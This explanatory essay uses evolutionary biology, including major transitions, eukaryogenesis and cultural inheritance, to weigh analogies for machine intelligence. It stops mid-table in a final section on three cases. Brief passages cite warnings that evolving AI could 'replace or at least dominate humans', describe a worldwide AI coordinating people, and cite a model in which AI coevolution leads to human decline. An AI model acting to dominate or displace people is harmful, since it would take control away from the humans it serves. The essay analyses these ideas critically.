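# Evolutionary transitions and the replacement of biological adaptations as analogies for machine intelligence

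## The comparison and the ideas it rests on

An evolutionary analogy for machine intelligence is an argument that forecasts the effects of AI by comparing it with a rare event in the history of life, such as the appearance of the first self-copying molecule, the origin of brains, or the replacement of one hereditary material by another. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI systems may soon undergo Darwinian evolution. Szathmáry, a biologist who co-wrote the standard account of the major transitions in evolution, warned in a release from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, that such systems could "replace or at least dominate humans".

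A related argument is that people improve ideas faster than natural selection improves genes, so a technology can overtake an ability that took millions of years to evolve. A post on OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, points out that computer chips already process information much faster than a living cell does. By this reasoning, intelligence may be the next ability that technology overtakes.

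Both arguments lean on a handful of ideas from biology.

### Selection, replicators and adaptations

Natural selection is the process by which traits that help their bearers reproduce become more common over the generations. One of Darwin's own examples was the wolf. Wolves with especially long legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they raise more offspring, which inherit the long legs. After many rounds the trait has spread through the population. The evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

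- Individuals differ from one another (variation).
- The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Offspring take after their parents in whatever makes the difference (heredity).

None of the three mentions genes, which is why theorists have also tried them on immune cells and on the spread of ideas.

An advantageous variant spreads by compound growth over generations, so the time it takes depends on how long a generation lasts. Suppose one individual in a thousand carries a variant, carriers leave 10% more offspring than the rest, and each offspring is an exact copy of a single parent. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 999 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so after $n$ generations it is $1.1^n/999$. Carriers become the majority when this ratio passes 1, after 73 generations. That takes about a day and a half for a bacterium that divides every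 half hour, and roughly 1,800 years for a species with 25-year generations.

Philosophers have found gaps in Lewontin's conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects the main ones. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, pointed out that success and heredity have to occur together in the same individuals. Suppose some long-legged wolves have many pups that do not take after them, while others have only a few pups that do. On average, long legs go with more pups and pups resemble their parents, yet the population may not change. A population can also change without meeting the conditions, if fitness is measured by simply counting offspring. When two variants leave the same number of offspring on average but one breeds in half the time, the quicker one will spread.

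Selection can also keep a population's makeup stable. If each of two types does better when it is the rarer one, their proportions settle at fixed values. So evidence of selection is not by itself evidence that a large change is coming.

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" in 1976 because he needed a broader term than "gene". His later definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), is "anything in the universe of which copies are made". Evolution also requires that copying occasionally introduce changes and that later copies inherit them. Dawkins judged replicators by how long their lineage of copies lasts, how many copies they leave and how accurate the copies are. A replicator need not do its own copying. DNA does not replicate on a glass slide, but elaborate molecular machinery inside a cell copies it, much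 as a photocopier copies a page.

Dawkins thought that natural selection required replicators. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith and others reply that it needs only offspring that resemble their parents, not exact copies. This seems right under Lewontin's conditions, which require only a correlation between parent and offspring. "Replicator" is still a useful word for things that leave near-perfect copies, including AI models.

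An adaptation is a trait that natural selection built because it helped its bearers reproduce. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 3 Summary*, which accompanies a textbook on evolution, defines adaptations by their history, counting a feature as an adaptation for some function only if it evolved by natural selection for that function. A bird's wing meets this test, but the redness of blood presumably does not, since it is a by-product of the molecule that carries oxygen. Adaptations are also imperfect, either because improving one function would harm another or because a helpful mutation never occurred. An engineer facing the same task may be free of both limits, and the argument about technology overtaking biology depends on that.

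### Culture as a second inheritance

People inherit culture as well as genes. In *Cultural Evolution*, Mesoudi (2024) uses "culture" broadly to mean any information that people learn from one another, including skills, beliefs, languages and institutional rules. Lewontin's conditions apply fairly directly to culture. *Not by transmission alone* matches variation to the invention of new behaviours and artefacts, heredity to their passage from person to person, and selection to whatever makes some of them last. The paper also criticises researchers for studying transmission far more than invention.

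Genetic and cultural inheritance differ most in who inherits from whom. A person gets genes once, at conception, from two parents. Ideas can come throughout life, from parents (vertical transmission), from other members of the parents' generation (oblique) or from peers (horizontal). The geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published mathematical models of vertical and oblique transmission in 1973, and *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024) dates the quantitative field from that work. Later models showed that horizontal transmission produces faster change than vertical. A useful trick can reach most of a village in a week, during which hardly anyone is born. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* gives an example in fish, in which minnows learn from one another to recognise a predator in much less than a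 generation.

Culture does not always change quickly. The same paper describes how great tits, small woodland birds, tend to adopt the most common foraging method around them, which keeps traditions stable and can slow a population's adjustment when conditions change. Traditions that pass from parent to offspring can also be very stable. The claim that ideas move faster than genes therefore applies only to certain routes of learning, and it can fail where people learn mainly from their parents or copy the majority.

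Human culture also accumulates. Other species have traditions, but only human knowledge and skills unambiguously build on themselves over time. Mesoudi illustrates this with the 66 years between the Wright brothers' first flight and the Moon landing. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that innovations come from many people across a society learning from one another, and that talented individuals get too much credit. An idea-based technology is a tool that develops this way. People store its design in minds, writing or software and improve it there, without any change in their genes. Mesoudi asks whether AI might be a third form of evolution, alongside genetic and cultural evolution, but leaves the question open.

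### How an AI model is made and copied

The developers of an AI model choose its general structure, the data it learns from and the measure of success, but they do not write its behaviour by hand. The model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on examples, a process that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes in detail. The weights store what the model has learned. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but duplicating one is cheap by comparison, because the weights are a computer file that can be copied exactly. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, contrasts this with learning that depends on the quirks of particular hardware,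 as a brain's does, where knowledge is lost when the hardware dies and is slow and painful to pass on beforehand. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each train on different data and pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that nobody can withdraw such a release afterwards, and that a user who trains the model further can distribute the altered version. Weights therefore fit Dawkins's definition of a replicator, although their variation comes almost entirely from deliberate changes rather than copying errors. Whether selection then shapes them is a harder question.

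### Predicting from past cases

Suppose a brother and sister have to empty their late mother's house. They count eight rooms, allow two hours for each, and decide that one weekend will be enough. This is an inside view, a prediction from the parts of the job and how they fit together. Their neighbour ignores the rooms and asks five families how long the same job took them. The answers range from three weeks to four months, so she tells the pair to expect about two months. She is taking an outside view, and the five families' experiences are her reference class, the set of past cases she considers similar enough to the new one to use in predicting it.

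The distinction goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and people also use it in practice. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association, which in 2005 encouraged planners to add reference class forecasting to their usual methods, especially for non-routine projects. The two terms are also used for other contrasts, as the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* mentions, but only the narrow sense matters for comparisons with evolution.

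The neighbour has the advantage of not needing to foresee what will go wrong, such as a full attic or letters that nobody can bring themselves to throw away. Her method's weakness is that the forecast depends on which families she chooses. If two of the five had farmhouses with barns, leaving them out might cut her forecast by weeks, and she can't tell from the numbers whether she should. Choosing cases is harder for someone who predicts AI from the history of life, because there are only a few events, spread over billions of years, and people still disagree about which of them belong in the class.

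Most evolutionary comparisons are outside views, but the argument from ideas and genes is partly an inside view because it rests on a proposed cause, the speed of cultural learning, and on what would follow from it. This makes the argument's steps easier to test separately.

### Four conclusions

People use these comparisons to support four different conclusions, and often shift from one to another. The weakest is that a large change will come. The others concern how fast the change will be, whether one party (a company, a state or an AI system) will gain most from it, and what will happen to the predecessors, in this case humans.

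Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future*, an opinion article published the week after the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, touches on all four. Its main biological example is multicellular life. Bacteria and other single-celled organisms persisted after animals and plants evolved, and some found new homes in animals' guts. This is decent evidence that older forms of life can survive the arrival of far more elaborate ones. It isn't evidence of how fast such changes happen or which newcomers gain most, so we can't use it to predict whether AI will transform the economy in three years or three hundred.

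The article's other lessons need support beyond the comparison with multicellular life. The article argues that AI will probably advance incrementally because the equipment for building large bodies evolved in small steps. But small steps can still add up to fast change if they follow one another quickly. The warning about extreme inequality has even less to do with multicellular life. It rests on an economic argument, which may well be right, that those who control AI will collect the profits while others lose their jobs.

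The main comparisons differ in which of the four conclusions they suit:

- The first replicator turned chemistry into evolution, and writers cite it mostly for the sheer size of the change.
- The major transitions are changes in how life stores and passes on information, many of which also bound once-independent units into a larger one; *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* gives the example of the complex cell, which most likely began as a union of a bacterium and its host.
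- *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* takes up the possibility that humans and AI are themselves heading for a transition, with the emphasis on whether a new, higher-level unit of selection could emerge.
- In the evolvable AI of Müller and colleagues, the AI systems are the evolving population, and the worry is what happens to the humans around them.
- Genetic takeover is the gradual displacement of one hereditary material by another that arose within the organisms it first served, which makes it a comparison about predecessors above all.
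- The replacement of adaptations by idea-based technology concerns single abilities, such as flight or calculation, and asks whether general intelligence is one more of them.
- Brains and human intelligence are the precedents closest in subject matter, and *Transitions in cognitive evolution* approaches changes in cognition through the framework of major transitions.
- Growth modes are long periods in which the economy, or an earlier measure such as brain size, doubles at a roughly steady rate, and the jumps between them are the usual basis for forecasts of speed.

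## What biologists count as a major transition

The standard account that Szathmáry co-wrote is *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a 1995 book with the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith. The two wanted to explain how some lineages became so much more complex over about 3.5 billion years, and they proposed that a few unusual events did much of the work. *Early evolution without a tree of life* gives their eight in order:

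1. Replicating molecules came to live together in compartments, the forerunners of cells.
2. Separate genes joined into chromosomes.
3. RNA, which had both stored hereditary information and done the cell's chemical work, gave way to DNA and protein.
4. Simple cells without a nucleus (prokaryotes, which include bacteria) gave rise to complex cells with one (eukaryotes).
5. Asexual clones gave rise to sexual populations.
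6. Single-celled eukaryotes gave rise to animals, plants and fungi.
7. Solitary animals gave rise to colonies, such as those of ants and termites, in which most members do not breed.
8. Primate societies gave rise to human societies with language.

Two features recur in the list. The first, found in many of the events, is that units that could once reproduce alone could afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The second is a change in how living things store and pass on information. Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, calls these the higher individuality criterion and the information criterion. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry never claimed that every event on the list met both.

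Chromosomes are a small example of why independent units would join together. Suppose an early cell carries two loose copies of each of ten essential genes, and each copy drifts at random into one of the two daughter cells. Each daughter has a 3/4 chance of getting at least one copy of any given gene, so its chance of getting all ten is $(3/4)^{10}$, or about 6%. If the ten genes sit on one chromosome and the cell has two copies of it, the chance is 75%. According to Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, avoiding such losses was one of the forces that favoured chromosomes. Another was that linked genes copy at the same time, so none can outnumber the others by copying itself faster.

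### The 2015 revision

Szathmáry's paper also shortened the list to seven. It treated the origin of chromosomes as the last phase in the origin of the first cells. It removed sex because a mating pair does not become part of anything larger or produce mating pairs as offspring. Sex also seems to have arisen together with the complex cell. Szathmáry left open whether sex would stay off the list. The paper's one addition was plastids, the compartments in which plants and algae carry out photosynthesis, which descend from bacteria that a complex cell engulfed.

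The revision also adopted a distinction from the biologist David Queller. In a fraternal transition, similar units stay together and later specialise in different tasks, as when cells divide but do not separate. In an egalitarian transition, different kinds of units combine, each with something the other lacks. Unrelated partners lack the genetic reason to cooperate that relatives have, so they need some arrangement that gives each a fair share in reproduction.

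West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set out exactly when kinship removes conflict. Suppose an individual can help a relative produce $B$ extra offspring at the cost of $C$ offspring of its own. Selection favours helping if

$$r_h B > r_o C,$$

where $r_h$ is the helper's genetic relatedness to the offspring it helps to raise and $r_o$ its relatedness to its own. Take $B = 3$ and $C = 2$. In a clone both values of $r$ are 1, so helping pays. If the helper's mother has mated with a new male, the extra offspring are half-siblings, with $r_h = 1/4$ against $r_o = 1/2$. The comparison is then 0.75 against 1, and helping doesn't pay, even though the family as a whole would have had one more offspring.

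When $r_h$ equals $r_o$, the two terms cancel and each helper does best by doing whatever produces the most offspring. The two are equal in clones and in families whose parents mate for life. West and colleagues report that permanent multicellular bodies and insect colonies with sterile workers have evolved only under these conditions. Slime mould bodies form from cells that gather from the surroundings, and they have remained temporary.

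### How two microbes became one cell

The complex, or eukaryotic, cell is the hardest case for cooperation because its founders were unrelated. One belonged to the Asgard group of archaea, single-celled organisms that look much like bacteria but form a separate branch of life. The other was a bacterium whose descendants are mitochondria, the compartments that supply most complex cells with energy. Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, compared rival family trees for thousands of groups of related proteins. In the best-resolved set, half of the total statistical weight favoured Asgard archaea as the closest relatives of the eukaryotic versions. The bacterial partner's clearest contributions were to energy production and to making the iron–sulphur clusters that many proteins need.

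Biologists have long argued about whether the mitochondrion or the rest of the complex cell came first. One side held that only mitochondria could have supplied enough energy per gene for a cell to become complex. Szathmáry objected in 2015 that mitochondria may have been necessary for very large genomes without being necessary for the first steps towards complexity.

Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, put the steps in order by dating gene duplications. When a gene duplicates, the two copies accumulate different mutations, and the amount of difference, calibrated against fossils, gives a date for the duplication. They dated duplications in 135 gene families, 95 of them from archaea and 40 from bacteria. The host's lineage split from its closest known archaeal relatives about 3 billion years ago. Over the next several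 hundred million years, it duplicated genes for an internal skeleton, internal membranes and parts of a nucleus. The partnership with the bacterium was probably under way by 2.2 billion years ago, and 85% of the duplications in archaeal genes had happened by then.

This is good evidence against the view that the mitochondrion came first. The dates of individual duplications depend partly on the dates assigned to the species tree, but the order stayed the same when the team varied those assumptions. The study can't establish how the bacterium got in. Genes for the cell's digestive compartments duplicated at about the same time as the earliest bacterial ones, so it is unclear whether the host could swallow other cells yet.

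Once the bacterium was inside, it and its host could at first reproduce together without special machinery. A microbe that lives and multiplies inside a cell ends up in the daughter cells when that cell divides, as *Inheritance through the cytoplasm* points out. The same review describes microbes that can spread both by infection and by inheritance. In host populations that kept growing, these microbes evolved a stronger tendency towards inheritance, because a dividing host gives them many chances to be passed on.

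The two partners also had to coordinate their division. A bacterium that divides too slowly will be missing from some daughter cells, and one that divides too fast may overrun its host. In the most successful population simulated in *Intracellular signaling in proto-eukaryotes evolves to alleviate regulatory conflicts of endosymbiosis*, some of the host's gene products came to act inside the symbiont as well, which let the host synchronize the two cell cycles. Something similar may have happened in real eukaryotes, where the nucleus now regulates much of what mitochondria do. It is still unclear how the partnership survived before such controls existed. *Breath-giving cooperation*, a review of the rival hypotheses, argues that this is easier to explain if the bacterium began as a parasite than if the two began as neighbours exchanging nutrients, because parasites already multiply inside their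 hosts.

#### What kept the conflicts in check

A cell contains many mitochondria, each with its own DNA. A mutant that copies its DNA faster but produces less energy will spread within the cell while harming it. Passing symbionts from host to offspring removes much of this problem. West and colleagues note that if all the symbionts in a host are clones and can't infect other hosts, they can reach more hosts only by helping their own host reproduce.

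Sex brings the problem back, because two cells fuse and their mitochondria end up in the same cell. Most species avoid this by passing on mitochondria from only one parent, usually the mother, and Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, counts this as how complex cells resolved the conflict. But the pattern may have evolved for a different reason. *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria* acknowledges that the conflict theory has been the leading explanation for over three decades, but argues that selection instead acted against cells with a mixture of mitochondrial types. Under either explanation, inheritance from one parent leaves fast-copying mutants with fewer competing mitochondria to displace.

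The control is incomplete. *Modes and mechanisms for the inheritance of mitochondria and plastids* describes increasingly common reports of animals inheriting some mitochondria from their fathers. In some plants, genes outside the nucleus make the male parts sterile. Mitochondria usually travel in seeds, not pollen, so they benefit when a plant puts its resources into seeds, even if that is worse for the plant's nuclear genes.

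#### What could no longer be undone

As symbionts died inside the host, their DNA leaked out and some of it inserted itself into the host's genome. *An Evolutionary Framework for Understanding the Origin of Eukaryotes* describes how the host then began to make the symbiont's proteins. Those proteins had to get back into the mitochondrion, and Kay and colleagues date duplications in the genes for its import machinery to between about 2.2 and 2 billion years ago. Once the nucleus had working copies of the mitochondrion's genes, the mitochondrion could lose the originals. Most of its genes have since moved to the nucleus or disappeared, so it can't live alone.

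Maynard Smith and Szathmáry called this contingent irreversibility. A return to independence is possible in principle, but the history of the lineage has made it extremely unlikely. West and colleagues mention that some parasites have lost their mitochondria altogether, but in those cases the host lineage evolved to live without mitochondria, and the mitochondria did not go back to living freely.

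Eukaryotes evolved slowly. More than a billion years passed between the host's split from other known archaea and the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes, including roughly 400 to 500 million years after the partnership began. As with the later rise of animals and plants, the microbes that did not join the partnership survived, and prokaryotes are still the most abundant organisms on Earth. The transition therefore doesn't support forecasts of rapid change, and a forecaster who cites it as a precedent has to distinguish the predecessors that became part of the new individual from those that didn't.

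### Does the list hold together?

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list is one of several. *Early evolution without a tree of life* presents it alongside one by the biochemist Nick Lane, which includes photosynthesis, sight, consciousness and death, and one by the biologist Eugene Koonin, which includes the origin of viruses. Anyone can draw up such a list, so its author needs to say what the entries have in common.

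McShea and Simpson (2011), in *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution*, called this missing ingredient theoretical unity. They compared modern sequences of transitions with the Great Chain of Being, the old ranking of organisms from lowest to highest with people near the top. They asked what increases from fish to reptile to mammal to human if these steps form a series. Unless someone names and measures that quantity, which might be intelligence, energy use, or something else, the series may reflect little more than our interest in ourselves.

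The philosophers Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell renewed the criticism in 2016. The blog post *Time for a revision?* groups their objections into three: an assumption of progress, a lack of unity and missing events. They thought the list should have included the oxygenation of the Earth by living things, which changed conditions for nearly everything that came later. According to Saberi, they propose treating these events as turning points of various kinds instead of looking for a single category.

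The other common remedy is to keep only the individuality criterion. In an article that shares its title with the 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, the philosopher Okasha would drop the genetic code, the change from RNA to DNA, sex and language. Okasha finds a change in "how information is transmitted" too unclear to define a category. The remaining events all involve free-living units forming a larger one, so there is some hope of a general theory about them.

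West and colleagues turn the individuality criterion into two conditions. The members must depend on one another to reproduce, and there must be so little conflict among them that the group acts as one organism. Some groups meet only one condition:

- Social aphids have little conflict, but their queens can still breed without the soldiers.
- *Melipona* bees depend on their colonies, yet 5 to 14% of individuals compete wastefully to become queens.
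- Humans meet neither condition.

Szathmáry anticipated this remedy and called the double definition "a feature rather than a bug". The two criteria often go together because a new individual may need a new kind of inheritance to function. In an animal's body, for example, liver cells must produce liver cells and skin cells must produce skin cells, although both carry the same genes. Cells pass on chemical marks and other signals that control which genes are active, and these form a second inheritance system inside the body.

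That connection is real, but it doesn't make sex or language the same kind of event as the origin of the complex cell. The narrower definition seems better for prediction, because if something is true of several mergers, we can reasonably expect it to be true of another merger, but we have much less reason to expect it of a new way to pass on information.

The narrower definition no longer tracks importance. About 60 million years ago an amoeba called *Paulinella* took in a photosynthetic bacterium that became part of it. West and colleagues count this as a full transition in individuality. Szathmáry classes it among the "limited transitions", those that haven't led to a great diversity of descendants. Language has transformed the planet but, on the strict view, hasn't created a new individual. So a major transition in the strict sense won't necessarily have large effects.

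Extensive cooperation also doesn't mean that a transition is coming. Multicellularity has arisen at least 16 times, which suggests that some mergers are fairly easy. But Okasha warns against assuming that every cooperative group is becoming an individual, since partial cooperation may be stable. This matters for human societies, which have a division of labour and dense communication. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023), the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, describes proposals that society is becoming a higher-level unit that may dominate the people in it, and treats the matter as controversial. Szathmáry is one of its four authors.

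### Where brains fit

The 1995 list doesn't include the evolution of brains. The individuality criterion also excludes it, because brains evolved in animals that already reproduced as wholes. Their nerve cells had already lost their independence, along with the rest of the body's cells.

Brains are more likely to qualify under the information criterion. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, whose work Saberi discusses, complained that the original theory concentrated on genes and neglected the information that nervous systems handle. They proposed five transitions based on kinds of learning, from simple changes in sensitivity to a stimulus up to human cultural learning. However, what an animal learns is normally lost when it dies. It is inherited only when other animals learn from the first one, and most of their proposed transitions don't require that.

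The biologist Andrew Barron and the philosophers Marta Halina and Colin Klein instead suggest a separate series for cognition. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution* they define a transition as a change in the basic organisation of a nervous system that alters what its descendants can evolve. They identify five types of organisation:

- **Decentralised:** a hydra has a diffuse net of nerves and no brain.
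- **Centralised:** a flatworm's brain gathers information from the senses and sends commands to the body.
- **Recurrent:** an insect's brain feeds its output back into earlier stages of processing.
- **Laminated:** the brains of vertebrates and cephalopods run several looping systems in parallel.
- **Reflective:** a human brain can represent its own way of working through a task and change it.

They chose organisation over abilities because a list of impressive abilities tends to favour whatever makes humans special and invites a mistake about causes. Evolution has no foresight, so a benefit to distant descendants can't explain why a change first happened. Their account of recurrence, or loops in neural networks, avoids this mistake. A loop can use the same nerve cells several times where a one-way network would need extra layers, so selection could have favoured loops simply because they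 saved energy. Loops only later allowed activity to linger in the brain, which supports working memory and lets insects learn connections between events separated in time.

These transitions are also hard to reverse, because later abilities come to depend on the new organisation and a lineage that went back would have to give them up. This differs from the case of mitochondria, since no part of the animal loses an ability to reproduce. Barron and colleagues also deny that the series is a ladder of progress. A nematode worm can survive damage that would cripple an animal with a more elaborate brain, and many organisms manage without a nervous system.

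Saberi accepts that both cognitive series are coherent but argues that they form a separate category from the transitions in individuality, with no overlap. The two categories share only the fact that they open up new possibilities for evolution. This classification seems right to me, though the criterion of "what descendants can evolve" is hard to apply.

Biologists can work out in advance that a looping network can compute more than a one-way network of the same size, but they recognise a transition mainly by what the descendants later did. Barron and colleagues call their explanations speculative because brains do not fossilise.

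### A test for any candidate

The two criteria of 1995, together with the irreversibility that followed in the complex cell, yield three questions to put to any proposed transition.

**What is the new individual?** A major transition has to produce a whole that reproduces, and Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection have to hold for the wholes, not just for their parts. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) points out that tools and language have changed the course of human evolution without meeting this requirement, and raises the same question about humans and AI. Transmissible cancers also fail it. The facial tumours of Tasmanian devils spread from animal to animal and evolve as their own lineage, but they escaped from a larger individual instead of forming one.

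**What is the new inheritance?** The answer should say what passes from one generation to the next, by what route, and how much it can vary. Szathmáry distinguishes limited heredity, in which only a few types can be passed on, from unlimited heredity, in which the possible types far outnumber the individuals that will ever exist. A stretch of DNA only 100 letters long has $4^{100}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{60}$. New systems of inheritance tend to start out limited, so a candidate may count as a major transition before it can support much evolution.

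**Which partners have lost the ability to reproduce alone?** One partner may have lost it while the other has not. Mitochondria cannot reproduce outside a host cell, but a few host lineages have lost their mitochondria and still reproduce.

| Candidate | New individual | New inheritance | Independence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cell | The cell with its mitochondria | Two genomes pass on together | By mitochondria, and by nearly all hosts |
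| Higher termite colony | The colony | Signals and social learning | By queens and workers |
| Slime mould body | None that lasts | None | None; the cells can live singly for many generations |
| Human language | Disputed; none on the strict view | Learned words and grammar | None |
| Recurrent brain | None | None | None |

The question about independence is the easiest to get wrong, because every organism depends on others in some way. West and colleagues use the example of a male lion, which needs a lioness to mate with, zebras to eat and grass to feed the zebras. These needs don't make the lion part of a larger individual. Its cells are part of the lion because they can't reproduce for long outside its body except through its offspring. By the same standard, a person who can no longer do their job without a piece of software depends on it but can still reproduce without it.

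## Whether humans and AI could become one evolving individual

People and the software they rely on are still separate by the strict definition of an individual. Evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology and Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier think this could change. In a September 2025 opinion article in the journal PNAS, they asked whether humans and AI might come to form a single evolutionary individual, one that reproduces and undergoes selection as a whole.

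### The argument of Rainey and Hochberg

The article starts from the influence AI already has. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a press statement on the article from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists AI's effects on people's choice of partner, careers and access to education. These effects matter to evolutionary biologists because they can affect who has children, with whom, and how many.

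Feedback then strengthens the influence, because people's behaviour supplies the data that train AI systems, and the systems' output changes what people do next. A dating app, for example, may rank profiles by whom its users replied to before, which affects whom they meet and so what data the app collects. People also rely on AI systems for more of their memory, decisions and coordination, and find it harder to manage without AI. Rainey and Hochberg suggest that in the extreme case humans and AI would divide the work much as the partners in the complex cell did. Humans would supply reproduction, energy and bodies, and AI would be the centre for information, like the cell's nucleus. Selection could then act on the combination.

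The article's opening, reproduced in Bownds's (2025) blog post *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, describes an AI that is spread across the world's institutions, works as one system and does not replicate. Nobody has to design it as a whole, because economic competition could favour the systems that are best at lasting and at coordinating large numbers of people.

Rainey and Hochberg call the question of whether humans and AI could become a new individual "more speculative" than the usual concerns about AI's safety and its alignment with human values. They also concede that the comparison with the complex cell is imperfect. The two microbes that formed the cell each had a line of descent before they met, whereas people built AI, which makes AI more like agriculture or language.

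The last step is the weakest, because one worldwide AI coupled to all of humanity is a population of one, and selection can't act on a population of one. Bownds reads the article as describing competition between cultures, each combined with its own AI. That would supply several competitors, but they would still need offspring. Rainey had already explained in 2023, in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, why human societies don't have any. One society may expand and displace another, but Rainey compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain. Societies don't produce offspring that resemble them, as a beehive does when it produces a daughter hive, and giving each society an AI wouldn't change that.

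### A part that begins as a product

Rainey's 2026 article *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, in Comptes Rendus Biologies, addresses the missing reproduction. In an autogenic transition, a lineage itself produces a new component, which becomes a dependable part of how parents produce offspring. The lineage and its component then vary, reproduce and pass on their traits together.

When two lineages merge, both can already reproduce, and the problem is conflict between them. A component that began as a product, however, may have no descent of its own. It then has no rival interest to restrain, but it also has no heredity, so something has to start copying it from parent to offspring. AI systems have depended on people from the start, so their dependence can't be a sign that a transition has begun, and any such sign would have to come from the human side.

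Rainey relies on several biological examples:

- **Duplicated genes** arise inside a lineage and can change how its cells work, but they stay part of the same organism.
- **Transmissible cancers**, which occur in dogs and shellfish as well as Tasmanian devils, show that a lineage can generate a new evolving population from within, though these ones harm the animals they live in.
- **Cheating bacteria** come closest. In simple groups of cells, mutants appear that exploit the group. In some experiments these mutants went on to seed new groups, so they worked rather like a germ line, the cells from which an animal's offspring develop.

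The bacteria are the only example of a product taking part in its source's reproduction, and Rainey accepts that this is still a fraternal transition, since all the cells are relatives. The mutant cells that were the product could also already divide. The idea that humans and AI could become one evolving individual is coherent, but none of the examples shows a lineage absorbing something that had never reproduced, which is what would have to happen with AI.

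Rainey considers how different kinds of AI would affect such a transition. A worldwide system that doesn't replicate, like the one in the 2025 article, could change how humans evolve, but Rainey now places it largely outside full Darwinian individuality because the human–AI combination never reproduces. AI systems with their own evolving lineages could merge with humans as other lineages have merged, with the same kinds of conflict. In a model from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), for example, selection can preserve some helpful behaviour in AI, but too little to prevent human decline. The clearest candidate for an autogenic transition is AI that children inherit from their parents.

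#### How a rule could stand in for heredity

Rainey described inherited AI in the 2023 paper. Suppose a law requires everyone to have an AI device and copy its contents to a new device for each child. Children would then inherit their parents' AI without it being encoded in anyone's genes. Rainey calls this kind of outside help ecological scaffolding and illustrates it with a pond where single cells settle on reeds and grow into mats, one mat to a reed. When a mat collapses, a cell from another mat colonises the empty reed and founds a mat like the one it left. The cells have no mechanism for reproducing mats, but the spacing of the reeds lets the mats reproduce in a crude way.

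A laboratory experiment in the same paper used red and green bacteria that were otherwise identical. The experimenters put a mixture of the two in each of 60 wells. A community with equal numbers of each looked yellow. Every 48 hours, the experimenters discarded the 30 communities furthest from yellow and started two new communities from small samples of each of the others. Yellow communities remained after 35 rounds. When the experimenters chose the survivors at random, the green cells, which grew faster, took over every community. Selection among groups can therefore overcome selection among cells, provided that something outside the groups keeps copying them.

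Rainey expects the outside help to become unnecessary eventually, because selection favours groups that copy themselves reliably. If a community has a 1 in 10 chance of resembling its parent, the chance that the resemblance lasts three generations is 1 in 1,000. If a mutation that makes the partners interact raises the chance per generation to 1 in 2, the chance over three generations rises to 1 in 8. In a mathematical model that Rainey cites, the resemblance persisted after the outside help ended.

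The experiment didn't test that last step. It also took 70 days, whereas 35 human generations, at 25 years each, would take 875 years. Rainey calls transitions between humans and AI "imminently realizable". A government could pass the law soon, but the law would have to stay in force for a very long time for selection to work.

### A looser standard

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, makes the broader claim that AI already marks a major transition. The claim appears in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?* The chapter lists the individuality and information criteria, along with a division of labour, as features of such transitions.

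The chapter then adds farming, cities and the Industrial Revolution to its list of transitions. Farming tied people to their crops and animals. City dwellers specialised and came to rely on writing, schools and banks. Coal-burning engines released so much energy that Agüera y Arcas compares them to mitochondria. AI continues the series as a partnership between people and machines that can predict and model the world as brains do. These events share mutual dependence and new carriers of information. The chapter also lists individuality as a criterion, but no longer applies it.

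The chapter's main evidence is that people today would manage badly alone. The Pirahã, a people of the Amazon, can walk into the jungle with no tools and return three days later with food. Agüera y Arcas argues that people in modern cities could no more survive alone than a cell could outside the body. The chapter also considers a nuclear weapon that explodes high above the United States and destroys most of the country's electronics. In 1924 this would not have been a catastrophe, but today it would soon cause mass death.

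People are vulnerable because they depend on the power grid, but they depend on it as lions depend on grassland, not as a cell depends on its body. A New Yorker can move to a farm and raise children there, and New York itself doesn't reproduce.

The looser standard still partly supports the conclusion that AI will bring a large change, since farming and coal did. It gives no reason to expect humans and AI to merge, because none of the added events turned people into parts of a new individual. Agüera y Arcas also argues that transitions are coming faster because better learners give rise to still better ones. But counting farming, cities, industry and AI as transitions will make recent ones seem more frequent whether or not the pace has increased.

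### Three cases

The three questions about individuality, inheritance and independence have different answers for a phone user, a firm run largely by AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) and an imaginary family.

| Case | New individual | New inheritance | Independence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
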